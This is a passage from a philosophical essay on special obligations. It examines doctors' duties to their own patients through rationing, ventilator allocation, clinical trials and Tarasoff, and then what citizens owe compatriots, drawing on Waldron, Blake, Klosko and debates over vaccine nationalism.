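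That comparison supports the standard view more than Hardimon's. If the doctor must go to her own hospital because she agreed to work there, her agreement creates the obligation and her role only determines its details. In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), Simmons replied to Hardimon that a version of the standard view is true, and that this is why it is standard.

Moreau (2023), in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, suggests that roles also matter because institutions give some people power over others and make those others dependent on them. An army gives a commanding officer information and authority that her soldiers lack, so she has to look after their safety in a way that a better-placed bystander does not. Moreau thinks she has this duty even if the army is badly organised or its cause is unjust. If she decides that she must stop fighting, she has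 to get her soldiers to safety before she leaves.

Similarly, an anaesthetist who learned in the middle of an operation that her employment contract was void would still have to keep her patient breathing. A voluntarist can reply that she took on this duty when she gave the injection, whatever her contract said. That reply is hard to rule out, because doctors nearly always do something to begin a patient's care.

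Moreau's account also improves on a simple division between good and evil roles. A doctor who works in a brutal prison has no duty to the governor to certify prisoners as fit for punishment, but she does have duties to the prisoners, who have nobody else to treat them. The account still lacks a general test. Moreau wants one that excludes any obligation incompatible with respect for the equal value of people's lives without excluding every obligation that demands real sacrifice, but is unsure how to state it.

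### The doctor as a limited friend

In "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976), the lawyer Charles Fried defended professional loyalty by comparing it to friendship. He asked how a decent lawyer could work hard for an unsavoury client, and thought doctors faced a similar question when they devoted themselves to one patient even though their time might do more good elsewhere. One of Fried's earlier books was the source of Williams's example of the man who can save his wife.

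Fried's argument starts from individual freedom. Everyone must meet the demands of justice, but these do not use up all of a person's concern, and "we are entitled to reserve a portion" of it for people we choose. Friends do this for each other. Fried called a lawyer or doctor a special-purpose friend because she does it for a limited purpose, treating a client's legal interests or a patient's health as her own. Strictly, this establishes only a doctor's prerogative to give a patient more than an equal share of her concern. She becomes obliged to do so only once she has taken him on.

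Edward Dauer and Arthur Leff objected in 1977 that lawyers serve clients only as long as the clients pay enough, and expect no loyalty in return. Fried had anticipated part of this objection. He thought that payment did not spoil the relationship, because what the professional does still depends on the client's needs. The objection is weaker still against a salaried doctor, who earns the same whichever patient she sees.

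Ben-Moshe, in *The Physician as Friend to the Patient*, collects other objections to the idea that doctors and patients are friends. Friends want to spend time together, but many patients would rather have a competent stranger, especially for an abortion or a sexually transmitted infection. Doctors may need detachment to do painful things well, and befriending every patient would exhaust them. The relationship is also unequal, because doctors know about their patients' bodies and lives, have legal powers over them, and owe them things that patients do not owe in return. Ben-Moshe concludes that doctors and patients are not friends in the ordinary sense, but that a doctor can still be a friend *to* a patient. The two would share the aim of benefiting the patient and discuss as equals what counts as a benefit, since the doctor knows more about medicine and the patient knows more about what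 he values. Ben-Moshe offers this as an ideal for some encounters and does not claim that it describes most of them.

A more serious weakness of Fried's comparison with friendship is that it describes how a devoted doctor behaves better than it explains why she must put her patients first. People may choose their friends for their charm and may let a friendship lapse. If a doctor's concern were optional in the same way, a surgeon could withhold it from a rude patient and give it to a nicer one. A friend might also bend rules, as Dave does for Carl in *Death in Brunswick*, but a doctor who falsifies a waiting list to help her patient has done something wrong as a doctor.

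### What the codes promise

Most doctors also work under a published code. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, unanimously adopted its current code in 2022 after a four-year revision (*The revised International Code of Medical Ethics*, 2024). Under this code, the *International Code of Medical Ethics* (2022), a doctor's "primary duty" is to promote the health and well-being of individual patients. But doctors also have a responsibility to society, including future generations, and must manage shared resources fairly and prudently. Under an earlier version, doctors owed their patients "complete loyalty", a phrase the 2022 text omits.

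The American Medical Association (AMA) goes further in its *Opinion 1.1.1 Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026), which requires doctors to place patients' welfare above their "own self-interest or obligations to others". The AMA does not seem to mean this literally, which would stop a doctor from ever leaving her patient to collect her own sick child. Its *11.1.2 Physician Stewardship of Health Care Resources* (2022) describes the careful use of shared resources as compatible with the primary duty to individual patients, and its *Crisis standards of care* accepts that in a pandemic the welfare of the whole population counterbalances loyalty to one person. The AMA's position on scarcity also seems to have softened. An opinion that it reprinted (AMA, 2011) required a doctor to do "all that he or she can" for the individual patient, whereas *11.1.3 Allocating Limited Health Care Resources*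 (2022) refers to promoting patients' well-being.

In the report behind the latest wording, the AMA's ethics council based the duty on patients' vulnerability and doctors' public commitment to them. Patients need doctors' knowledge and resources, so they have little choice but to trust them. Doctors respond to that trust by pledging publicly, usually in an oath, to act for their patients' good. The AMA also dropped an earlier statement that the doctor-patient relationship generally begins by mutual consent. Under the latest wording, it begins when a doctor starts to serve someone's medical needs, which in an emergency may happen without the patient's agreement.

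A code of medical ethics is a kind of public promise to put patients first, though it cannot prove that doing so is right. A man who tells a doctor about his drinking because he trusts that promise has a claim on her that he would not otherwise have.

Two explanations of why a doctor should put her own patients first fit ordinary practice about equally well. The relationship may give her a basic agent-relative reason to favour them. Or all patients may do better if each doctor concentrates on her own, which would make the priority a useful rule. The philosopher Robert Goodin models special obligations in general on a hospital that assigns its patients to particular doctors. To tell the explanations apart, we need cases in which a doctor's loyalty to her own patient is bad for patients overall.

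### Rationing at the bedside

Peter Ubel and Susan Goold defined bedside rationing as a doctor's withholding a medically beneficial service because of its cost to someone other than the patient (quoted in *Bedside rationing by general practitioners*). Their definition requires that the doctor believe the service is in the patient's best medical interests, withhold it mainly to benefit someone else financially, and control whether the patient gets it. Refusing antibiotics to someone with a cold is not rationing, because they would not help.

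Norman Levinsky, a Boston physician, rejected bedside rationing in "The Doctor's Master" (1984). He held that doctors are "required to do everything that they believe may benefit each patient", whatever it costs society. He compared a doctor to a defence lawyer, who does not go easy on the prosecution because trials are expensive. Society may decide not to pay for some treatments, but a doctor should not make that decision for it while treating a patient.

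Defenders of rationing reply that small benefits can be very expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a £400 scan would find a treatable tumour in one of every 10,000 people with a certain kind of headache. Scanning them all would cost £4 million for each tumour found, and a health service could save many more lives with that money. No committee can write a rule for every headache, but the doctor knows details such as whether this patient's headache started after a bad week at work, so she is often the only person who can tell a nearly useless scan from a valuable one.

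American doctors appear to side with Levinsky. Tilburt, Wynia and colleagues (2013) found in *Views of US Physicians About Controlling Health Care Costs* that 78 per cent agreed they should be devoted solely to their individual patients' best interests, even if that was expensive. 85 per cent disagreed that they should sometimes deny a beneficial but costly service because other patients needed the resources more. However, 79 per cent also agreed that they should follow guidelines discouraging marginally beneficial care, which still does patients some good.

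Their behaviour was further from Levinsky's ideal. On the same questionnaire, which 2,541 doctors returned, 53 per cent reported that in the past six months they had withheld a service that would have been best for a patient because of its cost to the health system. They most often withheld prescription drugs (48 per cent) and MRI scans (44 per cent). Many doctors seem to object to the word "ration" more than to the practice. Among those asked whether "wise financial resource stewardship" was their responsibility, 88 per cent agreed, but only 22 per cent of those asked whether it was their responsibility to "ration" did.

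Levinsky thought that society as a whole gained from doctors' single-minded loyalty to their patients. His argument therefore does not treat loyalty as basic, and a rule consequentialist could make it too. Whether society does gain depends on where the money goes when a doctor withholds treatment. Norman Daniels pointed out in 1986 that an American doctor who refused a patient a treatment usually had no assurance that the savings would help anyone needier, whereas a British doctor worked within a fixed national budget. An impartial observer could therefore agree with Levinsky about American doctors but not about British ones.

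Suppose two family doctors share a fixed budget for scans. One knows that if she orders a scan for her own patient, her colleague's patient will miss one that is much more likely to help. If her loyalty is basic, she has a reason to order the scan anyway, though a stronger reason may outweigh it. The 85 per cent who opposed denying care to help needier patients seem to recognise such a reason. Levinsky's defence does not provide it, because the doctor's single-mindedness would be bad for patients as a group in this case. The arguments about rationing therefore mostly treat the obligation as a rule that serves all patients, although many doctors experience it as something more.

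### One ventilator, two patients

*Context and scale*, a paper on physician rationing, distinguishes ordinary allocation from extraordinary re-allocation. The hardest re-allocation cases involve taking equipment from a patient who is already using it. Suppose Frank is on an intensive-care unit's only ventilator when Grace arrives and needs it too.

| Patient | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Chance of survival without it |
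|---|---|---|
| Frank | 30% | 5% |
| Grace | 80% | 10% |

If Frank keeps the ventilator, the expected number of survivors is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. If Grace gets it, the number is 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85. So among a hundred such pairs, moving the ventilator would save 45 more people.

Frank's doctor might still give his life extra weight because he is her patient. Keeping Frank on the ventilator adds 25 percentage points to his chance of survival, and moving it to Grace adds 70 to hers. To justify keeping him on it, the doctor would have to count his survival as at least 2.8 times as important as Grace's (70 ÷ 25). If Grace's chance with the ventilator were only 40 per cent, moving it would add 30 points to her chance, and a weight of 1.2 would be enough to justify keeping Frank on it. A doctor with a modest pro tanto obligation to favour Frank should therefore move the ventilator to Grace in the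 original case, but not if her chance with it were only 40 per cent.

People who did not know whether they would be Frank or Grace would prefer a policy of moving the ventilator from Frank to Grace. If they were equally likely to be either, their chance of survival would be 42.5 per cent under that policy and 20 per cent if ventilators were never moved. Before he fell ill, Frank himself had better prospects under the policy that now takes away his ventilator. This is a strong argument from second-order impartiality, although it would be weaker if fear of losing a ventilator kept people away from hospital.

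The AMA's *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources* supports policies based on medical need, including urgency and the likelihood and expected duration of benefit, and rules out judgements of social worth. That excludes Godwin's reason for choosing the archbishop, which was the archbishop's book. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that doctors could justifiably move a ventilator from one patient to another, and that hospitals should warn patients of this at admission.

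Many people feel that taking a ventilator away from a patient is especially bad. Suppose Frank is on a ventilator that Grace also needs, and the same doctor is responsible for both, as often happens in intensive care. Her special obligations to the two are then equal, so they cannot favour Frank. If disconnecting him still seems worse than refusing him the ventilator in the first place would have been, the explanation must be something other than the bond between doctor and patient. It could be a duty not to take away what is keeping somebody alive, which people owe to strangers as well as to patients.

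Evidence about public attitudes to withdrawing treatment is mixed, and it concerns decisions about which treatments to fund, not about ventilators. *Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions* reports an experiment in which support for limiting access to treatments that were not cost-effective was 11 percentage points higher for withholding them than for withdrawing them. But *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding* found no significant difference, with average support of 3.61 for withdrawing and 3.57 for withholding.

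The obligation again looks like a rule for everyone's benefit, at least when the difference in survival is large. The doctor's relationship with Frank may matter more to who should make the decision. Many pandemic plans gave it to a triage officer who was treating neither patient. Such an officer can compare the patients more fairly, and Frank's doctor can keep arguing for him, then care for him if the decision goes against him. *Ethics of Unilateral Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders for COVID-19 Patients* argues that hospitals should appeal to scarcity to withhold resuscitation only while crisis standards of care are officially in effect, so that individual doctors can't decide for themselves that a busy night is an emergency.

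### Putting a patient in a trial

In a randomised trial, chance determines which treatment each patient gets. Suppose a doctor can enrol her patients in a trial comparing two drugs, and she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that drug A is better. If she enrols them, about half will get the drug she thinks is probably worse. If she owes each of them what she believes is best, it seems she cannot enrol anyone, and future patients will have to rely on guesswork.

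Fried also wrote about medical experiments, and in 1974 he introduced the term "equipoise" for balanced uncertainty between treatments. If this means that the individual doctor must be exactly undecided, one patient's encouraging response can end it. In 1987 Benjamin Freedman proposed a more robust standard, clinical equipoise, which requires honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. A doctor who favours drug A can then enrol her patients in a trial of drugs A and B with a clear conscience, because she knows that equally competent colleagues favour drug B and that her hunch is no better supported than theirs.

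Freedman's solution still puts the patient first, but the profession, rather than the individual doctor, judges what is best for him. A patient might reasonably object that he chose his doctor for her judgement. In 2003 Franklin Miller and Howard Brody made the more radical criticism that clinical equipoise wrongly applies the ethics of treatment to research, whose purpose is to produce knowledge. On their view, researchers must get proper consent and must not exploit people or expose them to excessive risk, but they do not owe participants the best available treatment. This is easier to accept when the researcher is someone the patient has just met than when she is his own doctor. The WMA (2025) is less willing to let doctors set aside their role in medical research. Its Declaration of Helsinki repeats the pledge that "my patient will be my first consideration".

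One feature of clinical trials fits the idea of a useful rule. While a trial is running, a monitoring committee usually sees the early results, but the treating doctors do not. A doctor devoted only to her own patient would want to know at once if one drug was doing better. Doctors in trials accept not knowing because stopping a trial at every early lead would often give the wrong answer, and patients in general would suffer.

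But consent fits better with an obligation to a particular person. A patient can agree to take part in research and so release his doctor from choosing his drug herself, just as someone can release a friend from a promise. Future patients cannot give that permission for him, however many there are and however much they would gain. A rule consequentialist could recommend requiring consent, since people would avoid hospitals that secretly experimented on them. But most people would think that a doctor who secretly enrolled a patient had wronged him, even if no one ever found out. Of all the things doctors do that affect the good of other patients, research most strongly supports the view that doctors owe each patient something basic.

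### Warning a stranger

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist at the university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They did so, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

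In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, the California Supreme Court held that when a therapist knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," so the therapist may have to break confidentiality to warn the person or tell the police.

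American law generally imposes no duty to warn strangers about what another person might do, but it makes exceptions for people with a special relationship to either the dangerous person or the victim. Surprisingly, the court based the therapist's duty to Tarasoff on his relationship with Poddar, because he had none with her. Morally, the case looks more like Jeske's poisoned drink. Anyone who overheard Poddar's plan and believed him would have had a moral duty to warn Tarasoff, so that duty was general. The therapist's special duty was to keep Poddar's secret, which conflicted with warning her.

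Both explanations can account for confidentiality. William Clark, who dissented from the part of the ruling that created the duty, argued that dangerous people would stop confiding in therapists who might report them, and so would miss treatment that might have prevented violence. His argument defends secrecy as a rule that benefits everybody, including potential victims. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Comparing states cannot show what any particular patient withheld, but if the estimate is right, more secrecy than the court allowed may be better for people in general.

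Someone who thinks the obligation is basic can instead say that a therapist owes silence to the patient who trusted her, but that a threat to a life outweighs it. On this view, the obligation still matters when it is outweighed. That fits the WMA's code, which permits disclosure without consent only in exceptional cases, as a last resort, and limits it to the minimum necessary information, recipients and duration. The therapist may warn Tarasoff that she is in danger, but may not tell her about Poddar's childhood. A well-designed rule would include the same limits, however, so the case does not settle which explanation is right. It mainly shows that neither explanation supports putting the patient's welfare above every obligation to others.

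### Loyalty within public limits

A common proposal in medical ethics is to leave the hardest comparisons between patients to public rules and let doctors be loyal to their own patients within those rules. *On the resuscitation of clinical freedom* argues that policymakers should make rationing decisions for the whole population, because they can consider what else the money could do. The doctor should then advocate strongly for her patient and do the best she can within the limits of the service. Under this proposal, the family doctors with the shared scan budget no longer have to decide which headaches qualify. Policymakers decide that, and each doctor makes sure that her patient gets whatever the rules allow.

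The alternative makes the doctor what the critics call a "double agent". According to *Who decides who goes first?*, a charter drawn up by American and European internists requires doctors both to promote their patients' best interests and to ensure that society distributes health resources equitably. In a shortage, a doctor who tries to do both at the bedside has to weigh her patient's interests against those of patients she will never meet. A patient who suspects that she is doing this has little reason to trust her.

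The proposal depends on the rules being fair. Norman Daniels and James Sabin argued that people who ration care must publish their reasons, rely on considerations that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, hear appeals, and have some means of enforcing these conditions. This is second-order impartiality applied to a health service. It can give both the patients who benefit and those who lose out a justification for the doctor's loyalty, but it makes that loyalty depend on a wider system that she does not control.

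A rule that gives the last intensive-care bed to the patient with the better chance still leaves room for judgement, because somebody has to estimate the chances, and that person may be the doctor who wants the bed for her patient. If she reports a 50 per cent chance as 60, she advocates for her patient more effectively but cheats a patient whose doctor was honest. In a survey of American doctors that Matthew Wynia and colleagues published in 2000, 39 per cent admitted that in the past year they had at least sometimes exaggerated a patient's condition, changed a billing diagnosis or reported symptoms the patient didn't have, to get insurers to cover care. A doctor who is loyal within the rules must not do this, even when she is sure that her patient needs the treatment.

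Doctors may also think the rules are wrong. *Guidelines and clinical priority setting during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of Norwegian doctors, found that many considered the priorities medically indefensible. They may have seen that rationing had gone too far, or been unable to accept any rationing that hurt their own patients. A doctor who disagrees with a rule can appeal, protest and tell her patient about an effective treatment that the health service will not fund. It is much less clear when she may break the rule for him. A rule that doctors break whenever they disagree with it protects nobody, but a doctor who never breaks one may let a patient die because of a committee's mistake.

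## What fellow citizens owe one another

Unlike doctors, most citizens did not choose their position, but states still require a great deal of them. A teacher in Gothenburg must obey Swedish law and pay Swedish taxes, and much of what she pays helps people in Sweden who are already far richer than most people in the world.

She might ask why she should obey and support the Swedish state in particular, when Norway's laws are about as good. She might also ask why people in Sweden should get her help before needier people elsewhere. An answer to one question doesn't necessarily answer the other. For example, she might still have to pay her taxes even if the Swedish parliament voted to spend its whole welfare budget in Niger.

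Many accounts of what fellow citizens owe one another depend on something other than citizenship. Two invented people illustrate this. Luiza is a Brazilian nurse who has lived and paid tax in Leeds for twelve years without becoming a British citizen. Tom is a British citizen whose parents took him to Spain when he was two, and he has never been back. If British people owed something to their fellow citizens simply because they share a citizenship, they would owe it to Tom and not to Luiza.

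### Obeying one state rather than another

John Locke thought that only agreement could put a free adult under a government, but he knew that nearly everyone is born under one without agreeing to anything. His solution in *Two Treatises of Government* (1690) was tacit consent. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that anyone with "possessions, or enjoyment, of any part of the dominions" of a government thereby consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts, whether they own land or only travel on the highway.

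Living in a country and using its roads does not meet the conditions that Simmons set for real consent. Nobody tells a woman in Leeds that driving to work counts as agreeing to British rule, or gives her a date by which to object. To refuse, she would have to leave her home, job and family and find another country willing to admit her. The same problem would arise there. David Hume compared people in her position to a man whom sailors carry aboard a ship while he is asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority merely by staying aboard, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

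Tacit consent also fails to distinguish citizens from tourists, who use the same highways. Locke accepted this, and held that only an express promise makes someone a permanent member of a society. On his account, most native-born citizens have the obligations of long-term visitors. The theory works best for immigrants who swear an oath when they become citizens, but they are a small minority.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin did without consent. He compared political obligations to those of family and friends, which people have because of a shared life they may never have chosen. But history and geography produce only what he called a bare community. In a true community, which does create obligations, members must accept four things:

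1. Their obligations hold specially within the group, and are not just what they owe to everyone.
2. Each member owes them to each other member, and not only to the group as a whole.
3. The obligations come from a more general concern for one another's well-being.
4. The group's practices show equal concern for all its members.

Sixty million strangers cannot all feel concern for one another, but Dworkin replied that the conditions describe the best interpretation of a group's practices, not its members' emotions. An attractive consequence of the fourth condition is that a state that treats a minority with contempt loses its claim on that minority's loyalty.

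But Jeske points out that a white supremacist organisation could meet all four conditions, since its members might be scrupulously fair and kind to one another. A defender of Dworkin could say that the members do have obligations to one another, but that their duties to everyone else always outweigh these obligations. Jeske asks why a joint commitment to mistreating other people should create any obligation at all, and it is more natural to think that it creates none. Dworkin could add a condition that the group must treat outsiders justly, but a rich country that ignored poverty abroad might then fail it too.

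John Rawls suggested a more universal starting point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). On his view, everyone has a duty to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", whether or not they have agreed to. Dworkin objected that this duty cannot explain why Britons should support Britain's institutions in particular, since they would seem to owe French institutions the same support if those are also just.

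The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1993) tried to answer him in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*. Suppose a father is dividing a cake equally among his five children, and the boy next door points out that "an equal slice for each" entitles him to some. The father can reply that he meant each of his own children, and if the boy has already had cake at home, the reply is fair. Waldron calls such principles range-limited. New Zealand's tax and welfare laws are also range-limited, because they are meant to settle fairly the claims of people who live there. Those people are insiders, and someone living in Lyon is an outsider.

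Insiders and outsiders have different duties toward an institution. If an institution has the job of dividing a fund equally between A and B, neither may take more than half, and both must accept its rulings when they disagree about how much half is. These duties don't apply to outsiders, who have no share in the fund, but outsiders must not sabotage the division.

Waldron's example of sabotage is the *Rainbow Warrior* affair. In 1985 French agents bombed a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour, killing one person aboard. French officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. Those officials had never agreed to uphold New Zealand's laws and had gained little or nothing from them. Waldron concludes that only a general duty not to undermine just institutions, wherever they are, can explain why obstructing the investigation was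 wrong.

Waldron still has to explain why principles of justice may stop at a border. Following Immanuel Kant, he argues that people who live side by side will come into conflict over land and other resources, and cannot wait for the whole world to agree before they set up courts to prevent violence. Limiting justice to a border is therefore provisional. He allows that Bangladeshis might do nothing wrong by interfering with a rich country's system if they were trying to replace it with one that treated them justly too.

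Simmons raises a further difficulty. He imagines that some people in Montana set up an institute to help philosophers, run it with perfect fairness, and send him a bill. He plainly need not pay it. Waldron replies that an institution can bind people only if it does something that justice requires, can do it effectively, and is the one that people have most reason to recognise in that territory. The institute cannot bind Simmons because justice does not require extra help for philosophers. If it helped homeless people who were entitled to more than the state gave them, and nobody else was doing so, Waldron thinks Simmons might have to pay.

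In most places, the organisation that people have most reason to recognise is the state already in charge. On Waldron's theory, conquerors therefore gain a claim to obedience too easily. If Sweden annexed Norway overnight, gave every Norwegian a vote and governed as well as Norway's own parliament had, Norwegians would soon seem to owe Sweden obedience. Waldron can say that Sweden was wrong to destroy a just institution, but he would find it harder to say what Norwegians should do ten years later.

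For ordinary cases, though, Waldron does derive a special obligation from a duty that everybody has, but it falls on residents rather than citizens. Luiza must obey British law and pay British taxes, while Tom, like any outsider, mostly has to avoid undermining them. Waldron himself says that the distinction does not come from citizenship as such. He adds that after years in the United States he still feels a fierce loyalty to New Zealand, including its sports teams, and that his theory does not explain this loyalty.

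### Helping compatriots first

In *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, the political theorist George Klosko (2009) reports that income per person in 2006 was about $43,500 in Sweden and $250 in Rwanda, where around 60 per cent of people lived on less than a dollar a day. The money that makes a poor Swede somewhat more comfortable would do far more good in Rwanda.

Paul Gomberg argued in *Patriotism Is Like Racism* (1990) that partiality to compatriots is no more justified than racism. Both favour people for belonging to a group, usually one they joined by birth. The comparison is a problem for anyone whose only reason for helping a compatriot is that he is "one of us", since a racist can give the same reason. But citizens also make laws together, pay for one another's hospitals and sit on one another's juries, and sharing a race creates none of these connections.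 Anyone who uses one of them to defend priority for compatriots must accept that the duty is owed to everyone who has that connection, and only to them.

In *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005), the cosmopolitan Simon Caney argues that the usual reasons for justice within a country also apply between countries. If a girl's prospects should not depend on her parents' class or race, it is hard to see why they should depend on which side of a border she was born. Anyone who disagrees has to find what Caney calls a disanalogy, a morally important difference between relations within states and relations across them. Klosko adds that the difference must also explain why compatriots should share their wealth, since countries can differ in many ways that have no bearing on who should get what.

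David Miller thought the difference was national identity. In *On Nationality* (1995) he described a nation as a community whose members recognise one another as belonging together, share a public culture and a homeland, and see themselves as continuing a common history. He later argued that a relationship creates special duties if it is valuable in itself, if the duties are an essential part of it, and if it does not rest on injustice. He thought nationality could meet all three conditions, and the third gives him a reply to Gomberg.

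Miller's argument makes sense of Waldron's loyalty to New Zealand, but nations and states often have different members. Many Scots and Catalans feel they belong to a nation without its own state, and Belgium contains two large language communities that share rather little public culture. A Catalan who accepted Miller's argument might conclude that she owed more to other Catalans than to people in Seville. Luiza may feel British after twelve years in Leeds, while Tom may feel entirely Spanish. Miller also argued that people are more willing to pay for a welfare state when they identify with those it helps. That may be true, but it concerns what people are willing to do, and they might be unwilling to pay even if they owed it.

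Michael Blake's *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) starts instead from the fact that states coerce people by threatening them with fines and prison, which interferes with their ability to run their own lives. A state must therefore be able to justify its laws to each person it coerces, on terms that person could not reasonably reject. The poorest have the most reason to object, so the state must show them that no other arrangement would have left them better off. This leads Blake to Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only when they benefit the worst off. Foreigners live under other states' laws, so they have no such claim, though Blake thinks that rich countries must still relieve extreme poverty abroad.

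Klosko doubts that coercion leads to equality in this way. Everyone, including the poor, needs protection from violence and so already has good reason to accept a state that provides it. He thinks that economic justice in Blake's argument "functions almost as a bribe" to make the poor agree. This is a little unfair to Blake. A state also enforces laws on property, contracts and tax, which help to determine how rich each person is. A cleaner may be glad to have police and still ask why they should protect this particular distribution of wealth.

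The more serious problem is that states coerce foreigners too. Klosko mentions rich countries that drive hard bargains in trade talks, though some people would call that pressure rather than coercion. Arash Abizadeh gives the clearer example of armed guards who turn a migrant back at the border. They are using force against him, so by Blake's reasoning the state owes him a justification as well. That justification can differ from the one it owes citizens, because the state does not govern the whole of his economic life, but it has to appeal to more than the fact that he is a foreigner.

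In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel added that citizens supposedly author the laws that coerce them. The state acts in their name, and this gives each of them a special claim against arbitrary inequality. In *Associative Duties and Global Justice* (2010), the political theorist Jonathan Seglow suspects that this argument is circular. If people count as authors only because they are citizens, authorship cannot explain why citizenship matters. Requiring authorship also gives odd results. British law coerces Luiza every day, but she cannot vote in a general election. Tom may well have a vote, though British law hardly affects him. A dictator who ruled by force without pretending to act in his subjects' name would seem to owe them less justice than an elected government owes its citizens.

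Klosko's own account relies on what citizens produce together. Nobody can lead an acceptable life without law and order, defence and basic public health, and a state can provide these only if nearly everyone obeys the law and pays tax. He argues from this to economic justice in several steps:

1. Everyone in the territory must contribute to these essential goods.
2. People reasonably disagree about how to provide them, for example about whether to have a conscript army.
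3. People who must contribute should have an equal right to take part in those decisions.
4. The right means little to someone who works sixteen hours a day or cannot read.
5. So contributors must each have enough income, education and leisure to use it.

This fills the gap Klosko found in Blake, but the result is fairly modest. Someone could have enough money to follow politics and still be much poorer than her neighbours, and Klosko allows that limits on campaign spending could partly substitute for greater equality. The argument also does not cover people who cannot contribute. A severely disabled child who will never pay tax or vote gets no claim from it, though most people think she has one of the strongest claims on a welfare state. Klosko admits that anyone it leaves out would need some other principle.

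Klosko's second argument assumes that people must contribute to the scheme only if it shares its benefits and burdens fairly. This could require much more redistribution, but it covers only the wealth that depends on general cooperation, and Klosko concedes that it is hard to say how much of a country's economy that is. He also deliberately leaves open how to weigh duties to fellow citizens against duties to the global poor. His arguments therefore explain why the Gothenburg teacher owes something to poorer people in Sweden, but not whether she should help them before Rwandans.

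Klosko says people owe these duties to one another "not qua fellow citizens but as fellow participants" in providing essential goods. Luiza participates and Tom does not, so by his reasoning she should have a vote. If a country could not defend itself without NATO, its citizens would also have duties to people in other member states, and a serious enough threat from disease or climate change could extend these duties to everyone in the world.

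Seglow comes closest to defending duties to compatriots as such. He thinks that valuable relationships create special obligations, and that citizenship is such a relationship because citizens debate, vote, serve on juries and maintain institutions together, even though most of them never meet. He grants that it is a thinner tie than family or friendship, and expects duties of global justice to outweigh it for the near future. The value of the tie is hard to judge. Citizens of a healthy democracy may gain a good deal from governing themselves together, but following the same recycling rules, as Luiza also does, is not much of a relationship.

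### Who gets the vaccine?

The COVID-19 pandemic made this dispute practical. In January 2021 the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that at least 49 richer countries had administered 39 million vaccine doses, while one of the poorest had administered 25 in total. He argued that young, healthy adults in rich countries should not get vaccines before health workers and older people in poor ones.

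Later that year, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed a compromise called Fair Priority for Residents in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism*. A government may keep vaccines for its residents until deaths from the disease fall to about the level of a bad influenza season, but must then share. They chose influenza because societies already treat its death toll as an ordinary risk, which they try to reduce without closing schools or ordering people to stay home. The government must also be taking reasonable public health measures, so it cannot keep extra doses to make up for its own negligence.

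Suppose, with invented figures, that a bad influenza season kills 2,000 people in a country of 10 million. COVID-19 would kill 15,000 in a year without vaccines. Vaccinating the 2 million most vulnerable residents would cut COVID-19 deaths to 1,900, and vaccinating another 6 million would cut them to 1,300.

| Residents vaccinated | Lives saved | People vaccinated per life saved | May the government keep the doses? |
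|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 million | 13,100 | About 150 | Yes |
| Next 6 million | 600 | 10,000 | No |

Doses for the first 2 million residents would save about as many lives at home as anywhere else, so even a slight preference for residents would justify keeping them. Doses for the next 6 million would save about 65 times as many lives if they went to equally vulnerable people in similar countries with no vaccine, so even someone who gave a compatriot's life ten times the weight of a foreigner's would have to send them abroad.

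The proposal is more controversial in cases between these extremes. Suppose the government has vaccinated its oldest residents and deaths have fallen to 4,000. Its next doses would go to residents in their fifties, but would save three times as many lives if they went to people in their eighties abroad. Under Fair Priority for Residents, the government may still keep the doses, because 4,000 is above the threshold. Like the priority Broad described, priority for residents holds only up to a certain minimum.

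*Crisis Nationalism* (2021), by Eilidh Beaton and colleagues, sets a stricter limit. It considers several arguments for national partiality and concludes that none permits a country to violate foreigners' human rights or worsen their deprivation, and that hoarding vaccines goes too far. Whether this forbids keeping the doses for people in their fifties depends on whether buying up scarce vaccine makes foreigners worse off or only fails to help them. When a rich country outbids a poor one for the same batch, it is closer to making foreigners worse off.

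The influenza threshold is also open to question. People accept influenza deaths partly because preventing more of them would cost too much or disrupt ordinary life, and that doesn't show that the same number of deaths is the right point at which to start saving foreigners. Still, governments can measure the threshold, and few voters would regard it as a betrayal. A government might argue for keeping more doses because its taxpayers funded the vaccine or because it needs them to reopen the economy. Emanuel and colleagues rejected both arguments. Paying for a vaccine may entitle a country to some return, but it hardly justifies letting people die abroad so that restaurants at home can open a month earlier.

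Residents get priority, so Luiza would get her vaccine in Leeds and Tom his in Spain. That makes sense if the priority exists because each government controls the hospitals, schools and public health rules in its own territory. It also fits Klosko's remark about disease, since an outbreak in one country can produce variants that spread everywhere, and controlling a pandemic is therefore partly a good that the whole world has to provide together.

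### The order of love

At the end of January 2025, US vice president JD Vance defended his government's immigration policy in a Fox News interview. He said that an American's "compassion belongs first to your fellow citizens" (Catholic World Report, *What is the 'ordo amoris'?*, 2025), but added that this did not mean hating foreigners. He called it a Christian idea that people should love their family first, then their neighbour, their community and their fellow citizens, and only "after that, prioritize the rest of the world" (National Catholic Reporter, *JD Vance is wrong*).

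The British academic and former minister Rory Stewart called this a bizarre reading of scripture. Vance, a Catholic, told people to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love". In a post that WLS-AM reproduced, he wrote that denying a hierarchy of obligations "violates basic common sense". He asked whether Stewart really thought he owed his own children no more than a stranger thousands of miles away.

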